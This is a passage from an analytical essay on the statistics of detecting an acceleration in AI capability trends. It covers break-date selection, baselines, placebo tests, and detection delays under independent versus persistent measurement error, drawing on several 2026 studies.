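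*TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI systems' judgment about research experiments, shows why it matters how a break date is chosen. It tested a break in the trend at each model release date that left at least three models on either side, and kept the date that fit best. The study's main measure, the compute multiplier, doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards. The 95% interval for the later doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Fixing the break at December 11, 2025 narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, but that date came from the same search, so the narrower interval overstates the certainty. It would be valid only if the date had been chosen for a reason other than its fit to the data.

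*TasteVal* also controls for a general acceleration by plotting this skill against the ECI instead of the calendar. If the skill had only kept up with that acceleration, the plot would be a straight line. It still bends, with a doubling every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 afterwards.

The earlier period needs fixed dates too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common standards for AI companies, warns that a moving baseline could hide a continuous acceleration. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every two years, and an analyst always compares the current pace with the average of the previous two years. The ratio will be 1.39 every time. After ten years, progress will be 32 times as fast, but no comparison will have shown even a doubling. If the baseline were fixed at the first two years, the pace would pass five times the baseline less than four years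 after those two years ended. However, if the fixed baseline is an unusually slow period, such as the year after GPT-4, all later progress will look fast.

The next step is to repeat the analysis at false break dates, when nothing special happened. If the true date gives a larger change than 19 false ones, the probability of that by chance is about 5%, provided the dates are far enough apart to be independent. The false dates should all come before the real one, since a later date would pick up part of the real change. AI records are too short for this test. Only six of the record scores in Epoch's first analysis came before April 2024, which allows just one false date if each side of a break needs three models. Cost data for many other technologies could provide more false dates, although those technologies may not behave like AI.

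The researcher then varies the rule for including data and reports every result. Epoch AI did this with its four ways of selecting models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* varied the benchmarks instead, dropping a random share of them in each of 100 runs. The median estimate of the pace was 0.54 capability units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that no small group of benchmarks produced the average pace, but the paper did not run the same check on the change in pace.

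Finally, before anyone has seen the new data, the researcher publishes the fitted trends, the measure, the inclusion rule and the date of the next check.

### How long detection takes

Suppose progress doubles from 8 to 16 points a year, and each model's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the new slope is

2 / √(sum of (t − average t)²)

where t is the date of each release in years. For three evenly spaced releases over six months, the sum is 0.125 and the standard error is about 5.7 points a year. The true rise of 8 points is then only 1.4 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. For twelve releases over two years, the sum is 4.7 and the standard error is about 0.9. The longer period helps because it has more releases and because they lie further apart.

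It is optimistic to assume that the errors in different models' estimates are independent. Models released in the same months often take the same new benchmarks, so if Epoch overestimates the difficulty of one benchmark, it will overestimate the capabilities of all those models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because few models have done well on them yet. Successive models from one company may also share strengths. When errors persist like this, each additional release mostly repeats the error of the one before it.

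In the extreme case, errors accumulate as in a random walk. The table gives the standard error of the new slope for yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 4 points, a size chosen so that both columns start at the same value.

| Time since the break | Releases | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 year | 6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 2 years | 12 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
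| 4 years | 24 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

To detect a rise of 8 points four times out of five, the standard error has to fall to about 2.9. This takes less than a year with independent errors but about two years with accumulating ones. More frequent releases would not shorten the second wait, because only time averages out the shocks. With accumulating errors, it would take 19 years to reach the precision that independent errors give in two. (These figures treat the old slope as exactly known. Six evenly spaced records over 28 months would leave an error of about 1.0 on it, which hardly matters in the first year.)

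Requiring the new trend line to start where the old one ended makes a change in slope detectable sooner. If the old trend is known exactly, three releases at zero, three and six months give the new slope a standard error of 3.6 points a year instead of 5.7. However, this requirement also makes a one-time jump look like a steeper slope. If scores jumped by 5 points and then continued at the old pace, the joined line would appear 12 points a year steeper after six months.

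*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found much shorter detection delays in a simulation. It created about 600 imaginary models over ten years, doubled their rate of progress partway through, and tested each on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. It then estimated the models' capabilities from their scores, fitted two joined lines to the frontier, and checked whether the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold. With moderate noise, this method detected the doubling within two to three months.

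The simulation has a realistic number of models and tests, since the paper's real data contain 179 models with an average of 7.4 scores each. But its noise is lower than in the example above. The simulation adds an error of 0.05 units to capabilities that improve by 0.55 units a year, so one standard deviation is about a month of progress, compared with three months in the example. Fifteen models over three months with errors of 0.05 would give a standard error of about 0.17 units a year, small enough to easily detect a rise of 0.55, but the example has only one or two releases in that time.

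Real models also vary more than simulated ones. The paper's scores for o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which all came out within a month in early 2025, are 2.29, 2.22 and 2.09, a standard deviation of 0.10. Noise also had the largest effect on detection time in the simulation. Raising it from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The share of models that sped up mattered less, and detection was 27% faster when all of them did than when only a quarter did. The simulated errors were independent, so these delays do not include the extra wait that persistent errors cause.

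The short delay also came with many false alarms. When the simulated models did not accelerate, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently doubled in pace, an alarm should raise that estimate to only 23%, even if the method never misses a real doubling. The paper recommends using its method to flag periods for closer study, and suggests that more principled statistical methods could do better.

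The threshold of two is also a problem. On real data, the method dated the break to April 2024 and estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95, so it would not have flagged the best-documented acceleration in the field. If the true ratio is exactly two, even very precise estimates will fall below the threshold about half the time. Early estimates vary widely, so some will cross it by chance, whether or not progress has sped up.

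Larger changes in pace are easier to detect. One criterion in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is whether a model makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. If the trend is 8 points a year, a fivefold speedup would raise scores by 10 points in three months instead of 2. That 8-point difference is four times the error on a single score, so one good release at the end of the period could reveal it. If the pace only doubled, scores would rise by 4 points, and the 2-point difference from the trend would be no larger than the error on one score.
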